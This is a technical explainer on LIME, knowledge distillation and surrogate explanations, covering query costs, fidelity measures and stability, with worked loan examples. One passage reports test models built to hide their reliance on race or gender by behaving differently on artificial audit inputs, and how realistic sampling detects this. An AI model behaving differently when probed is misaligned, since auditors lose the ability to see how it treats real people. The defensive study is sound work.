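The mixture helped every time, though by less than a point in the last pair, where the student was already nearly as good as the teacher. A poorly trained GAN greatly reduced the accuracy of a student that learned only from generated images.

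The same generated images made a student worse when it learned without a teacher. A generated picture of a cat may look more like a dog, which makes its label wrong in ordinary training. This isn't a problem in distillation, because the teacher's answer is the correct target by definition, however odd the picture. Liu and colleagues point out that information about the teacher is limited only by the number of queries one can make.

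Sometimes the training data are no longer available. *Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (2017) instead uses stored records of the activity in the teacher's layers. It adjusts random noise until the noise produces similar activity, then uses the resulting images as inputs. The method requires access to the teacher's internals, so it is unsuitable for a black box.

With language models, the inputs are texts. In 2025 and 2026, developers typically collect prompts from users or existing question sets, have a model write more, and train the student on the teacher's answers. In a variant called on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher gives its probabilities for each next word. The student's own writing becomes part of the input, so the teacher corrects mistakes that the student makes.

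### Inputs that could never occur

Generated inputs can fall in regions where the teacher had no training data. The teacher still produces predictions there, and the student learns from them as if they were as reliable as any others.

Suppose two features, a and b, are equal in every row of the training data. The formulas a, (a + b)/2 and 3a − 2b then agree on all real rows, and the teacher could have learned any of them. On an invented row with a = 1 and b = 0, they return 1, 0.5 and 3. If the teacher learned 3a − 2b, a linear student fitted to rows where a and b are drawn independently will give b a negative coefficient. That describes the formula accurately, but it misleads anyone who wants to know how the teacher's output varies across real people, because nobody has a high b without an equally high a. But an auditor who wants to know which formula the teacher uses needs unrealistic rows,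 where a and b differ.

LIME draws each feature in a table independently, which often produces unrealistic rows. These rows are even less useful for training a compression student. Bodensteiner notes that a teacher may predict strangely on them, and that a student which tries to fit those predictions does worse on the rows that matter. To address this, he mixed in some real rows, labelled by the teacher. Another remedy is to check the generated rows before labelling them. *TUTOR* (2020), a method for training neural networks on tables, uses classifiers to test whether the categorical values in a generated row fit its other features, then labels the row using rules taken from a random forest.

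Auditors also have reason to prefer realistic inputs because a model can behave differently on recognisably artificial ones. An explanation based on artificial inputs may therefore not describe how the model treats real cases.

Saito and colleagues tested whether better sampling helps with such models. They replaced LIME's samples with rows from a GAN designed for tabular data. They set the GAN's categorical features to the instance's values to keep the rows close to it, and discarded rows that the GAN's own discriminator rated as unrealistic. Their test models used a single sensitive feature to decide real cases but behaved differently on artificial ones. The table shows how often the explanation ranked that feature first.

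| Data set | Sensitive feature | Standard LIME | With realistic, filtered rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS records of defendants | Race | 0% | 99.9% |
| German loan applications | Gender | 0% | 60.8% |
| US communities | White share of population | 0% | 7.0% |

On the communities data, which have 100 features, the new method ranked the sensitive one among the top ten in 84% of explanations, compared with 9% for standard LIME. The sensitive feature rarely came first, possibly because realistic rows preserve correlations. If the white share of the population is correlated with income or housing in the generated rows, it is hard to tell from a linear student which of them the model uses, as with a and b above. Detection was also less frequent when the test models' makers had access to the new sampler, falling to 84% on COMPAS and 29% on the loan data.

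The gain on these models did not noticeably reduce the general quality of the explanations. Saito and colleagues measured how often the model gave the same prediction for inputs that shared the features named in the explanation. The rate rose from 71% to 73% on COMPAS and from 75% to 78% on the loan data, and fell from 83% to 81% on the communities data.

### What the queries cost

Producing 1,000 LIME explanations takes a million queries at 1,000 queries each, or five million at 5,000 each, the library's default for tabular data. A distilled tree may need only one set of 100,000 labelled inputs, the number Bodensteiner used for each of his students. LIME would then need fewer queries than the tree for fewer than 100 explanations at 1,000 queries each, or fewer than 20 at 5,000. If each query cost a tenth of a cent, a million queries would cost $1,000 and the tree's 100,000 would cost $100.

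A bank with one disputed refusal should therefore use LIME. If a bank has to explain every refusal, it would save queries with a tree, provided that a tree that approximates the whole model is accurate enough for individual applicants. The tree needs no more queries for later applicants until the bank replaces its model, when the analyst has to label a new set of inputs.

LIME could need far fewer teacher queries for tabular data. Because the default draws do not depend on the instance, an analyst could query the teacher once on 5,000 rows and reuse the predictions for every applicant, recomputing only the bin comparisons and the weights. But an unrepresentative set of draws would then distort all the explanations in the same way. Queries cannot be reused like this for texts or images, since each altered version comes from one particular original.

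Training a student network can take far more queries than training a tree. Liu and colleagues trained for 200 passes and generated new images throughout. In the mixture they chose for the first pair of networks, 80% of the images were generated. If each pass covered 50,000 images, the size of the training set, the teacher had to label about 8 million generated images with that mixture. Reusing only the training set would have required 50,000 queries, because the teacher's answers to those images can be stored.

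The number of queries also depends on how much information each answer contains. An analyst who receives only decisions, not probabilities, needs more inputs to find where the decision changes. LIME's library requires probabilities from a classifier, whereas distillation can use either probabilities or decisions.

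## Fitting the student and checking that it matches the teacher

After the teacher has labelled the inputs, the analyst fits the student to the labelled data. The fitting method and the usual measure of fidelity both depend on whether the student is a short formula, a decision tree or a neural network.

### Choosing the features in LIME's formula

LIME's formula may use at most K features, so the analyst has to decide which ones. Trying every combination is slow, because there are 142,506 ways to pick 5 features out of 30. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested a shortcut called K-LASSO.

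LASSO is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. As Zhou and colleagues set it out, it minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ xᵢⱼβⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

where yᵢ is the teacher's output on input i, xᵢⱼ is the value of feature j and the βs are the formula's coefficients. A large enough λ forces every coefficient except the constant β₀ to zero. As λ falls, features enter the formula, usually one at a time. An algorithm called LARS (least angle regression) traces this whole path efficiently. K-LASSO uses it as follows:

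1. Multiply each row of the pseudo-sample, inputs and output alike, by the square root of its weight. This halves a row with a weight of 0.25, which cuts its squared error to a quarter.
2. Put the features on a common scale and set all coefficients to zero. The residual, meaning the part of the output still to be explained, is the output minus its average.
3. Find the feature most correlated with the residual. Move its coefficient towards its least-squares value until another feature is equally correlated with what remains.
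4. Move both coefficients together until a third feature catches up, and so on. If a coefficient returns to zero on the way, drop that feature.
5. Stop when K features are in the formula and the next is about to enter. Keep the features, discard their coefficients and refit by weighted least squares.

Suppose that, around one applicant, a bank model's output has a correlation of −0.8 with debt, −0.5 with missed payments and 0.2 with years at the current address. The three features are uncorrelated, all variables are on a common scale, and K is 2. Debt enters first. When its coefficient reaches −0.3, missed payments are as correlated with the residual as debt is, so their coefficient starts to move too. The two coefficients are −0.6 and −0.3 when years at the address is about to enter. The refit then changes them to −0.8 and −0.5.

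The refit is necessary because LASSO's penalty shrinks the coefficients of the features it keeps. In this example, refitting raises R² from 0.81 to 0.89.

### Growing a tree on probabilities

The analyst who distilled the loan model fitted a tree to its decisions. Fitting the tree to the model's probabilities instead would use more of the information in each output and produce a different tree.

Tree-growing algorithms usually add one split at a time, choosing the one that most reduces how mixed the resulting groups are. A common measure of this mixing is the Gini index, 1 − Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of class k in the group. It is 0 when a group contains only one class and 0.5 when it is evenly divided between two. If the teacher returns probabilities, pₖ is its average probability for class k over the inputs in the group. If the tree software accepts only one label per row, the analyst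 can enter each applicant twice, for example as "repays" with a weight of 0.40 and as "defaults" with a weight of 0.60.

Over the bank's full range of applicants, the loan model's average probability of repayment is 0.65, which gives a Gini index of 0.455. The algorithm compares every possible threshold on every feature, including these two:

| Split | Average probability on each side | Gini index on each side | Average Gini index |
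|---|---|---|---|
| Income at $60,000 | 0.40 and 0.90 | 0.48 and 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Debt at $20,000 | 0.75 and 0.55 | 0.375 and 0.495 | 0.435 |

Income gives the best first split. The high-income branch needs no further split, because the model returns 0.90 for everyone in it. In the low-income branch, the best split is at a debt of $20,000, which produces one leaf with an average of 0.60 and another with 0.20.

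The tree fitted to decisions had this split at about $15,000, where the bank's decision changes. That point has no special role when the Gini index is computed from averaged probabilities, because reducing the index then amounts to reducing the variance of the probabilities within each group. The new tree follows the probabilities slightly better, with an R² of 0.93 compared with 0.91 for a tree split at $15,000. But it would approve low-income applicants with debts between $15,000 and $20,000, whom the bank refuses, so it matches only 94% of the bank's decisions, while the tree fitted to decisions matches nearly all of them. An auditor interested in refusals should therefore fit the tree to decisions.

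### Training a network on soft targets

A neural network that classifies inputs first computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, which is 1 in ordinary use. Raising it brings the probabilities closer together without changing their order. For a teacher whose logits are 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities are:

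| Temperature | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The softened probabilities are called soft targets. At temperature 1, a student learns little about class C, because the target for that class is close to zero. At temperature 4, the differences between the unlikely classes have more influence on the fit. An analyst who receives only probabilities can still soften them, since their logarithms equal the logits up to an additive constant, which doesn't change the softmax output. This fails if the teacher rounds small probabilities to zero.

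During training, the analyst divides the student's logits by the same temperature and adjusts its weights to reduce a loss. Stanton and colleagues write the loss as

α × H(true label, student) + (1 − α) × T² × H(soft targets, softened student)

H is the cross-entropy, −Σ pₖ log qₖ, which is smallest when the student's probabilities q equal the targets p. The weight α sets how much the true labels count. Training makes many passes through the data, and the finished student runs at temperature 1.

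The factor T² stops the teacher's influence from fading as the temperature rises. If a student starts with a logit of 0 for all three classes, the gradient pushing its first logit upwards is 0.53 at temperature 1. At temperature 4, it is 0.04 without the factor and 0.69 with it. At very high temperatures, training in effect fits the student's logits to the teacher's by least squares, with every class weighted equally. Stanton and colleagues suggest a moderate temperature, such as 4, for a student much smaller than its teacher, so that it mainly fits the teacher's top few classes.

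For a language model, the classes are the possible next words. Ramesh and colleagues compared three ways of training a student. Two train it to match the teacher's next-word probabilities, and the third uses only text the teacher generated. On instruction-following tests, only the methods that used probabilities beat ordinary fine-tuning. On common-sense questions, training on the teacher's text also brought a significant gain.

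### Three measures of the match

For LIME's formula, the natural measure of fidelity is an R² that uses the same weights as the fit:

R² = 1 − Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − gᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)²

Here fᵢ and gᵢ are the teacher's and the student's outputs, and f̄ is the weighted average of the teacher's outputs. On the five draws in the original loan example, LIME's formula scores above 0.999 with the weights. Without them it scores −0.38, which is worse than a constant guess. The score drops because the formula predicts 0.36 for the applicant with a $75,000 income, where the model returns 0.90. The weighted score is the relevant one for an applicant with a $40,000 income.

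For a classification tree, the usual measure is label agreement, the share of inputs on which teacher and student predict the same class. High agreement can be misleading. If the teacher approves 95% of a bank's loan applicants, a student that approves everyone agrees with it 95% of the time.

Accurate models also agree with each other because they are often right. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three independently trained models that are 55%, 75% and 95% accurate. The weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the middle one and the strongest must agree on at least 70%. The researchers therefore also measured how well each teacher agreed with a student distilled in the same way from a different teacher. That student often agreed with the teacher nearly as well as the teacher's own student did.

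For a network that predicts probabilities, a more sensitive measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ), averaged over inputs. It is zero only when the student's probabilities q equal the teacher's probabilities p. If the teacher's logits are 4, 2 and 0 and the student returns probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, they agree on the label, but the divergence is 0.18. The two measures can also rank students differently. In *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (2026), a study of image classifiers, label agreement was about the same for every teacher-student pair, but divergence was consistently lower for students that also learned to match the teacher's internal representations.

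A fidelity score applies only to the kind of input used to measure it. When Stanton and colleagues added 50,000 generated images to the distillation data, a student with the same design as its teacher agreed with it on 95% of the images used for distillation, but on fewer than 80% of the test images. In one experiment, rotating, flipping and recolouring the training images lowered agreement on the altered images to 60%, but led to better test agreement than some milder changes did. A score is hard to interpret unless the analyst also reports where the test inputs came from and whether the student had seen them.

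### Why capable students fall short

Stanton and colleagues wanted to know why students often fail to match their teachers. They trained students on the teacher's outputs rather than true labels, and often gave them the same architecture as the teacher.

Distillation worked as expected in an easy case, where the teacher was a small network trained on 200 handwritten digits, with an accuracy of about 85%. A student with the same architecture agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test images when trained on enough of the teacher's answers, for up to several hundred thousand images. With a larger network and photographs from 100 classes, agreement stayed below 80%.

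The researchers then tested possible causes. A lack of capacity could not explain why students with the same architecture as their teachers failed to match them, and larger students matched an ensemble hardly any better. Other architectures, a larger image collection and a set of film reviews gave similar results. More varied inputs helped only a little. With an ensemble of five networks as the teacher, ordinary cropping and flipping gave 84.5% agreement at temperature 4, and the best of many alternatives gave 86%. Agreement reached at most about 85% when students were trained on images the teacher had never seen.

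The main cause of the mismatch was optimisation, the process of adjusting the student's weights. In a simplified experiment, the student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of the training images after 300 passes and 83% after 5,000. A different optimiser, Adam, made the match worse. The researchers then started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. Training still ended in a poor solution when the teacher's weights made up 25% or less of the mixture, but agreement rose to nearly 100% when they made up 37.5%. This showed that a matching student existed, but training from a random start did not find it. Starting from the teacher's weights from before its own training made no difference.

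An analyst who can only query the teacher can't use this remedy, because it requires the teacher's weights. But the problem is specific to networks. Least squares always finds the best coefficients for LIME's chosen features on a given pseudo-sample, so any mismatch on those inputs comes from the limits of a K-feature formula or from the choice of features. Trees fall between these two cases, because choosing one split at a time can miss a better combination of splits.

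Capacity matters when the student is much smaller than the teacher. In the experiments in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), the divergence between teacher and student always grew with the teacher's size, and past a certain point, improving the teacher made the student worse.

### How much of the gain comes from the teacher?

If students match their teachers poorly, their improved accuracy may have another cause. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained over 4,000 models to test this. They compared distilled students with networks of the same design trained on true labels alone, and with networks distilled from a "teacher" that gave every class the same probability and so contained no knowledge.

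On one collection of photographs, students whose loss gave the teacher a weight of 0.9 disagreed with it on 15.1% of test images, almost the same rate as independently trained networks (15.3%). This teacher had almost memorised its training images. Its loss on them implies that it typically gave the correct class a probability of about 99.9%, so its outputs added almost nothing to the true labels. When the researchers trained the teacher on altered images, that probability fell to about 51%, and disagreement was 13.6% for distilled students, compared with 19.6% for independent networks. The most accurate networks, at 65.7%, had still learned from the uninformative teacher, while the best students of the teacher trained on altered images reached 64.4%.

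Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that distillation often works as a form of regularisation. They also found that when students did move closer to their teacher, they copied its errors disproportionately. When the teacher was trained on altered images, agreement rose by about 12 percentage points on inputs the teacher got wrong, far more than on inputs it got right. Some of this imbalance may arise because independent networks already agree on most inputs the teacher gets right, which leaves less room for agreement to rise.

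In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) gave students only a fraction of the images available to the teacher, and regularisation does not explain their results. They compared distillation with label smoothing, which resembles the uninformative teacher because it moves a little probability from the correct class to all the others equally. The table gives accuracy on photographs from 100 classes.

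| Share of the images given to the student | True labels | Label smoothing | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35.4% | 35.7% | 60.8% |
| 40% | 65.7% | 66.3% | 74.4% |
| 100% | 74.4% | 74.9% | 76.5% |

With all the images, distillation was only slightly better than smoothing. With a tenth of them, distillation gained 25 points and smoothing gained almost nothing, so the teacher's probabilities must have contained useful information. The two studies are compatible if a teacher mainly helps students trained on less data than it was, since Mason-Williams and colleagues did not limit their students' data in this way.

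The evidence on temperature also conflicts. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that higher temperatures reduced the match between student and teacher, whereas Stanton and colleagues found that a temperature of 4 improved it. A difference in the loss may explain this. Mason-Williams and colleagues' formula includes the true labels but omits the factor T², so a higher temperature also weakens the teacher's influence relative to the labels.

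### Accurate students that disagree, and faithful ones that fail

Suppose a teacher and a student each make the right yes-or-no decision for 90% of applicants. They agree on every applicant if they make the same mistakes, but on only 80% if they never make a mistake on the same applicant. A bank that wants a cheaper model would lose no accuracy in either case. But if the student is used to explain the teacher, 80% agreement means that it misrepresents the teacher's decision for one applicant in five, including the half of those cases where the student's own decision is right.

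A student can also match its teacher closely and still do the job badly. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, analyse a teacher that lacks one factor in the true relationship. A simplified version of their setting shows how this works. Let the truth be x + du, where x and u are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and d is the strength of the factor u. The teacher has learned only x, and the student returns 0.9x. Using half the mean squared difference as the error, as Hara and Hino do, gives:

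| Strength of the missing factor, d | Student's error against the teacher | Student's error against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.505 |

The error against the teacher stays the same because u never affects the teacher's answers. Hara and Hino prove the same result for a class of simple nonlinear networks. They propose using the gap between the two errors as a diagnostic. A large gap means the teacher needs improving, and a large error against the teacher suggests the student is too small. Computing the gap requires some true outcomes, which an analyst who can only query the teacher may not have.

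Ramesh and colleagues found that a student language model's performance dropped by as much as 40% when they distilled it from a teacher that lacked relevant knowledge because it had not been fine-tuned on the task.

When the student serves as an explanation, a gap of this kind is not a flaw. If the bank's model does not use an applicant's savings, a faithful explanation must not use them either, even if savings predict repayment well. Fidelity also matters for compression when the developer wants to preserve some property of the teacher besides its accuracy. In Stanton and colleagues' experiments with ensembles, the student that matched the teacher most closely was not always the most accurate, but it was always the best calibrated, meaning that its probabilities corresponded most closely to how often its predictions were right.

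### Richer students

A more flexible student can improve fidelity. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) replaced LIME's linear formula with a neural decision tree. They grew an ordinary tree on the weighted pseudo-sample, replaced each hard split with a smooth function, tanh(γ(x − threshold)), and then adjusted the thresholds and leaf values together by gradient descent. The teacher was a neural network with four hidden layers. The table gives the average R² of three kinds of student.

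| Data set | Linear formula | Ordinary tree | Neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Iris flowers | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Wine | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Forest cover | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| California housing | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Ames housing | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

The neural tree did best on seven of the eight data sets. The linear formula did better on Ames housing, which has 80 features, possibly because many features each had a small effect that a tree could not reproduce with a few splits. Ten other versions of LIME also beat the neural tree there. One of them, GLIME, keeps a linear formula but draws its inputs directly from the weighting kernel. It also beat the neural tree on the breast cancer data, so better sampling can help as much as a more complex student.

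The scores may also understate how well the linear formulas work close to the explained case. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos used distance weights to fit the students but weighted every generated input equally when computing R². In the loan example, equal weighting lowered a nearly perfect score to −0.38. A student that scores well without distance weights matches the teacher over a wider area, which is useful, but it may not be more accurate near the applicant.

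A smooth split is also harder to interpret than a hard one. With γ set to 1, a value 0.5 above the threshold gives tanh(0.5), or about 0.46, whereas a hard split would give 1. An input therefore follows more than one path through the tree, and a rule read from a single path only approximates what the student computes.

Global students have a similar trade-off between fidelity and readability. In 2023, Herbinger and colleagues tested trees with a linear formula in each leaf on simulated data. In one scenario, the teacher was a set of boosted trees, and the outcome was x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₂x₃ plus a little noise. Each feature was uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Without the noise, a single linear formula can account for at most 85% of the variance in this outcome, because it can't represent the product x₂x₃. Splitting at x₃ = 0 and fitting a linear formula on each side raises this to 96%.

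The experiments came close to that figure. The SLIM algorithm, which tries every split and refits the formulas on both sides, reached an average R² of 0.963 on new data with about 2 leaves, 0.981 with 7 and 0.991 with 14. Each leaf has a constant and three slopes, so going from 7 leaves to 14 for the last gain in fidelity increases the numbers to read from 28 to 56.

How an algorithm finds its splits can matter as much as the number of leaves. In another scenario, four linear formulas, each for its own region, fully described the outcome. SLIM and a similar algorithm, GUIDE, produced four leaves every time under one setting. Two others, MOB and CTree, tended to split on a different feature and had more leaves and lower fidelity. For smooth interactions such as x₂x₃, Herbinger and colleagues suggest also considering additive models with a few pairwise terms, which can represent the interaction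 without splits.

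## Why a repeat gives a different student

A fidelity score describes one student. Repeating the procedure with the same teacher and settings may produce a student with a similar score but a different explanation. Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest to tell benign from malignant breast tumours, then ran LIME 100 times on one case. Each run drew 1,000 inputs and chose 5 of the 30 features. LIME selected only three features consistently, and their order varied.

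### Five sources of variation

The random draws are one of five things that can change a student:

| What changes | LIME's formula | Distilled tree | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-sample | Affected | Affected, unless the inputs are a fixed set of real data | Affected, unless the inputs are a fixed set of real data |
| Settings | Kernel width, number of features | Depth, splitting rule | Size, temperature, weight on true labels |
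| Retrained teacher | Affected | Affected | Affected |
| Random steps in fitting | Not affected | Rarely affected | Affected |
| Slightly changed input | Affected | Same student | Same student |

Most research on this subject concerns LIME. *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Explanations* (2021) lists studies of LIME's settings, random draws and response to small changes in the input. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) repeats LIME at fixed settings and also varies the number of draws and the size of the neighbourhood.

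Two analysts who choose different settings get different students, even though the settings are not random. In the loan example, widening the kernel from $10,000 to $40,000 changed the explanation from debt alone to debt and income. Visani (2023), in *Meaningful Insights*, calls the kernel width LIME's main setting. Recording the width makes a result reproducible but doesn't show that the width was a good choice.

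Retraining the teacher can change the student even if the new teacher is just as accurate. For example, the two teachers may rely on different features that have the same values in every training example.

Random steps in fitting matter mainly for neural networks, which start from random weights and usually process the training examples in random order. This is why the independently trained networks in Mason-Williams and colleagues' experiments gave different outputs. Least squares has no random steps, so LIME always produces the same formula from the same pseudo-sample and settings.

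A slight change to the input affects LIME because LIME fits a new student for each input. Under the default binning, the first loan applicant's debt of $20,000 was at the top of the bin from $10,000 to $20,000, and the coefficient for debt was +0.07. One more dollar of debt would move the applicant to the next bin. The model's average output is 0.60 inside that bin and 0.67 outside it, so the coefficient would become −0.07. The applicant would be told that their debt hurt them instead of helping them, although the model's output had barely changed. More draws wouldn't prevent this, because these figures already assume unlimited draws.

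A distilled tree stays the same when an applicant's debt changes by a dollar. The change may move the applicant across a split and produce a different explanation, but the analyst can see that split in the tree.

### Measures of stability

The simplest measure for LIME compares the features that two runs selected. The Jaccard index divides the number of features that both runs selected by the number that at least one selected. Two runs that share four of their five features score 4/6, or 0.67.

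The index ignores order, so Zhou and colleagues also computed it for the first feature alone, the first two, and so on. Over 20 runs of LIME on a breast cancer case, the averages were:

| Features compared | Average Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| First | 0.61 |
| First two | 1.0 |
| First three | 1.0 |
| First four | 0.66 |
| First five | 0.59 |

The first two rows together imply that the same two features always ranked in the top two, but their order varied. An average of 0.61 means that one of them ranked first in 15 of the 20 runs and the other in 5.

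Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, propose two measures of stability across repeated runs, one for the choice of features and one for the size of their coefficients. Both range from 0 to 100. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the percentage of an explanation's features that two runs share, averaged over every pair of runs. Two runs that share four of five features score 80.

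Choosing features at random would produce a VSI above zero. In Visani and colleagues' case study, LIME explained a loan model with 7 of its 20 features. Two random sets of 7 would share 2.45 features on average, which gives a VSI of 35, so an index of 50 would be poor in that setting.

The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) works as follows:

1. For each run that selected a given feature, compute a 95% confidence interval for its coefficient.
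2. Find the share of pairs of runs whose intervals overlap.
3. Average these shares over all the features.

In the case study, Visani and colleagues ran LIME ten times on an applicant whom the model correctly classed as a good payer. Both indices were high with suitable settings, but the runs gave very different explanations when the kernel width and ridge penalty (which shrinks the coefficients) were badly chosen. Each set of ten runs took less than 12 seconds on a laptop, so there is little reason to rely on a single run for a model of that size.

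The natural measure for distilled trees is the share of runs that give the same structure. In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) distilled one fixed random forest 100 times and counted the distinct trees. Suppose 60 runs give one tree, 30 give another and 10 give a third. The most common structure has a share of 60%, but two runs picked at random agree only 45% of the time. The analyst also has to decide how many layers to compare and whether splits at incomes of $59,900 and $60,100 count as the same.

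Comparing structures makes little sense for neural networks, because networks with different weights can compute the same outputs. The analyst can instead give the same inputs to compression students from two runs and measure how often their predicted classes differ, or how far apart their probabilities are.

Fidelity to the teacher limits how often two students' predictions can differ. If each student disagrees with the teacher on 5% of inputs, the two students can disagree with each other on at most 10%. Fidelity doesn't limit differences in structure in the same way, since two trees can split on different features and still make similar predictions.

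### How a noiseless teacher produces varying slopes

LIME's slopes vary between repeats because the student does not fit the teacher exactly. Regression slopes also vary between repeated surveys, partly because people with the same income and debt behave differently. A deterministic teacher adds no such variation, because it always returns the same output for the same input.

In the loan example, the model's outputs for applicants with incomes below $60,000 all lie on one plane. If the analyst draws only from this group, least squares finds the same plane every time. The coefficients can vary only when some of the applicants drawn have incomes of $60,000 or more, where the model follows a different rule.

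Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, call this a "conspiracy" of nonlinearity and random inputs. They fit a line to each of two sets of five noise-free points from the same curve, and the two lines differ. When the points come from a straight line instead, both fits give that line.

To see how large the effect is, let m be the average input and r the misfit, meaning the teacher's output minus that of the best line for unlimited inputs. With n equally weighted inputs, the fitted slope differs from the best slope by approximately

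Σ r(zᵢ)(zᵢ − m) / (n Var(z))

An input to the right of m pulls the slope up if the teacher is above the line there, and down if it is below. With unlimited inputs these pulls cancel, because otherwise some other line would fit better. In a finite sample they don't quite cancel, and the remainder changes from run to run. The variance of the slope between runs is therefore approximately

E[r²(z − m)²] / (n Var(z)²)

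This is the noise-free, one-feature case of Buja and colleagues' general formula. The variance is zero if the misfit is zero everywhere.

The formula gives these results for the two straight lines fitted earlier to x², with 100 inputs each:

| | Local line | Global line |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Normal, mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.1 | Uniform from −1 to 1 |
| Best slope | 1 | 0 |
| E[r²(z − m)²] | 0.00001 | 0.0466 |
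| Var(z)² | 0.0001 | 0.111 |
| Standard deviation of the slope | 0.032 | 0.065 |

About 95% of local slopes fall between 0.94 and 1.06, so every run leads to much the same explanation. The global slopes mostly fall between −0.13 and 0.13, and half are negative, so someone who reads only the sign would conclude from some runs that x raises the output and from others that x lowers it. The standard deviation shrinks with the square root of n, so the global line needs about 420 inputs to be as stable as the local line is with 100.

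The textbook formula for the variance of a slope is E[r²] / (n Var(z)). It treats the misfit as noise whose size doesn't depend on the input, but the misfit of a line to a curve is often largest at the ends, where it has the most influence on the slope. The formula gives a standard deviation of 0.014 for the local line and 0.052 for the global one, both too small. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) recommends the "sandwich" formula, which allows for a misfit that varies with the input. It reduces to the textbook formula when the true relationship is linear and the noise has constant variance.

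This affects the CSI, whose intervals assume independent, normally distributed errors of constant size. With accurate intervals for plain least squares, the intervals from two runs would overlap about 99% of the time. With the textbook intervals for the local line, they would overlap only about 78% of the time. Drawing 100 times as many inputs would make the slopes ten times more stable, but the intervals would shrink by the same factor, so the index would stay near 78. An analyst who wants to know how much a coefficient changes between runs should therefore also report its standard deviation across runs.

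*Models as Approximations II* (2016) extends the mechanism from straight lines to all types of regression. If the model is misspecified, random inputs create variation in the fit. This variation can therefore affect a distilled student that cannot reproduce its teacher, as well as LIME's formula.

### Narrow kernels and many features

In the x² example, the local line was more stable because all its inputs came from a small region. Drawing inputs widely and then weighting them by closeness wastes queries on distant inputs, and with many features it can leave very few useful ones.

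Suppose a teacher has ten independent, normally distributed features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the explained input is average on all of them. Each sampled input has weight w = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the explained input and σ is the kernel width. A common measure, (Σw)²/Σw², estimates how many equally weighted inputs the weighted sample is equivalent to. With 5,000 draws, it is about 265 when σ is 1 but only about 2 when σ is 0.5, which leaves the student almost nothing to fit.

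*GLIME* (2023) proves a related result for the version of LIME that switches d features on and off. To bring the coefficients within ε of their limit with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to draw a number of inputs proportional to

d⁵ × 2⁴ᵈ × exp(4/σ²) × log(4d/δ) / ε²

Reducing σ from 1 to 0.5 multiplies this number by about 163,000. LIME may need far fewer inputs in practice, because the proof only shows that this many are sufficient.

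Widening the kernel to compensate creates another problem. Visani and colleagues point out that with many features, the nearest draw is almost as far away as the farthest, so the kernel gives all the draws similar weights and the explanation is no longer local. When they applied LIME to a loan model with 100 features, it gave low and nearly equal importance to almost all of them. They recommend reducing the number of features before training the model.

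### Near-ties

Selecting only a few features can make LIME's explanations unstable even when the teacher is perfectly linear. Suppose a loan model's score falls by 10 points for each standard deviation of debt and by 9.7 for each standard deviation of missed payments, and the two features are independent and normally distributed. A least-squares fit with both features recovers both effects exactly every time.

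If the explanation can contain only one feature, K-LASSO picks the one more strongly correlated with the score in that sample. With 1,000 equally weighted draws, the spread of each feature typically differs from its true value by about 2%, which can reverse a 3% difference in importance. About one run in six would name missed payments instead of debt, compared with about one in 900 with 10,000 draws. Zhou and colleagues add that LASSO tends to select some irrelevant features early, which further increases the variation.

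Trees have the same problem at every split. Suppose the teacher's output is the sum of two features, a and b, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Splitting on a at 0.5 is exactly as good as splitting on b at 0.5, so half of the runs start with a and half with b, however many inputs are used. If the tree has only one split, the two versions give different predictions for half of all inputs.

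In a tree with two layers, splitting on a and then b divides the inputs into the same four squares as splitting on b and then a, so the two versions make the same predictions apart from small differences in thresholds. A bank that runs the tree in place of its model would hardly notice the difference, but an auditor who assumes the first split is the most important would draw a different conclusion from each tree.

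Zhou, Zhou and Hooker note that choosing a different feature for a split near the top of the tree affects everything below it. They add that explanations of individual predictions usually rely on the bottom of the tree, where the structure varies most.

### How many inputs make a choice secure

An analyst can estimate from a single run whether a repeat would result in the same choice. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker derived a test of this for tree splits, and Zhou and colleagues later adapted it to LIME.

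Let d be the gap between the scores of the best two choices. For K-LASSO, a feature's score is its correlation with the residual. For a tree, it is the reduction in the Gini index. Each input contributes something to the gap, and s² is the variance of those contributions. The argument has four steps:

1. For large n, the measured gap is approximately normally distributed around the true gap, with variance s²/n.
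2. The gap in a repeat has the same distribution and is independent of the one already measured.
3. The difference between the two measured gaps therefore has a mean of zero and a variance of 2s²/n.
4. Given a measured gap of d, the analyst can treat the gap in a repeat as normally distributed around d with variance 2s²/n. The repeat makes the same choice if its gap is above zero.

The choice is secure at level α if

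d > Z_α √(2s²/n)

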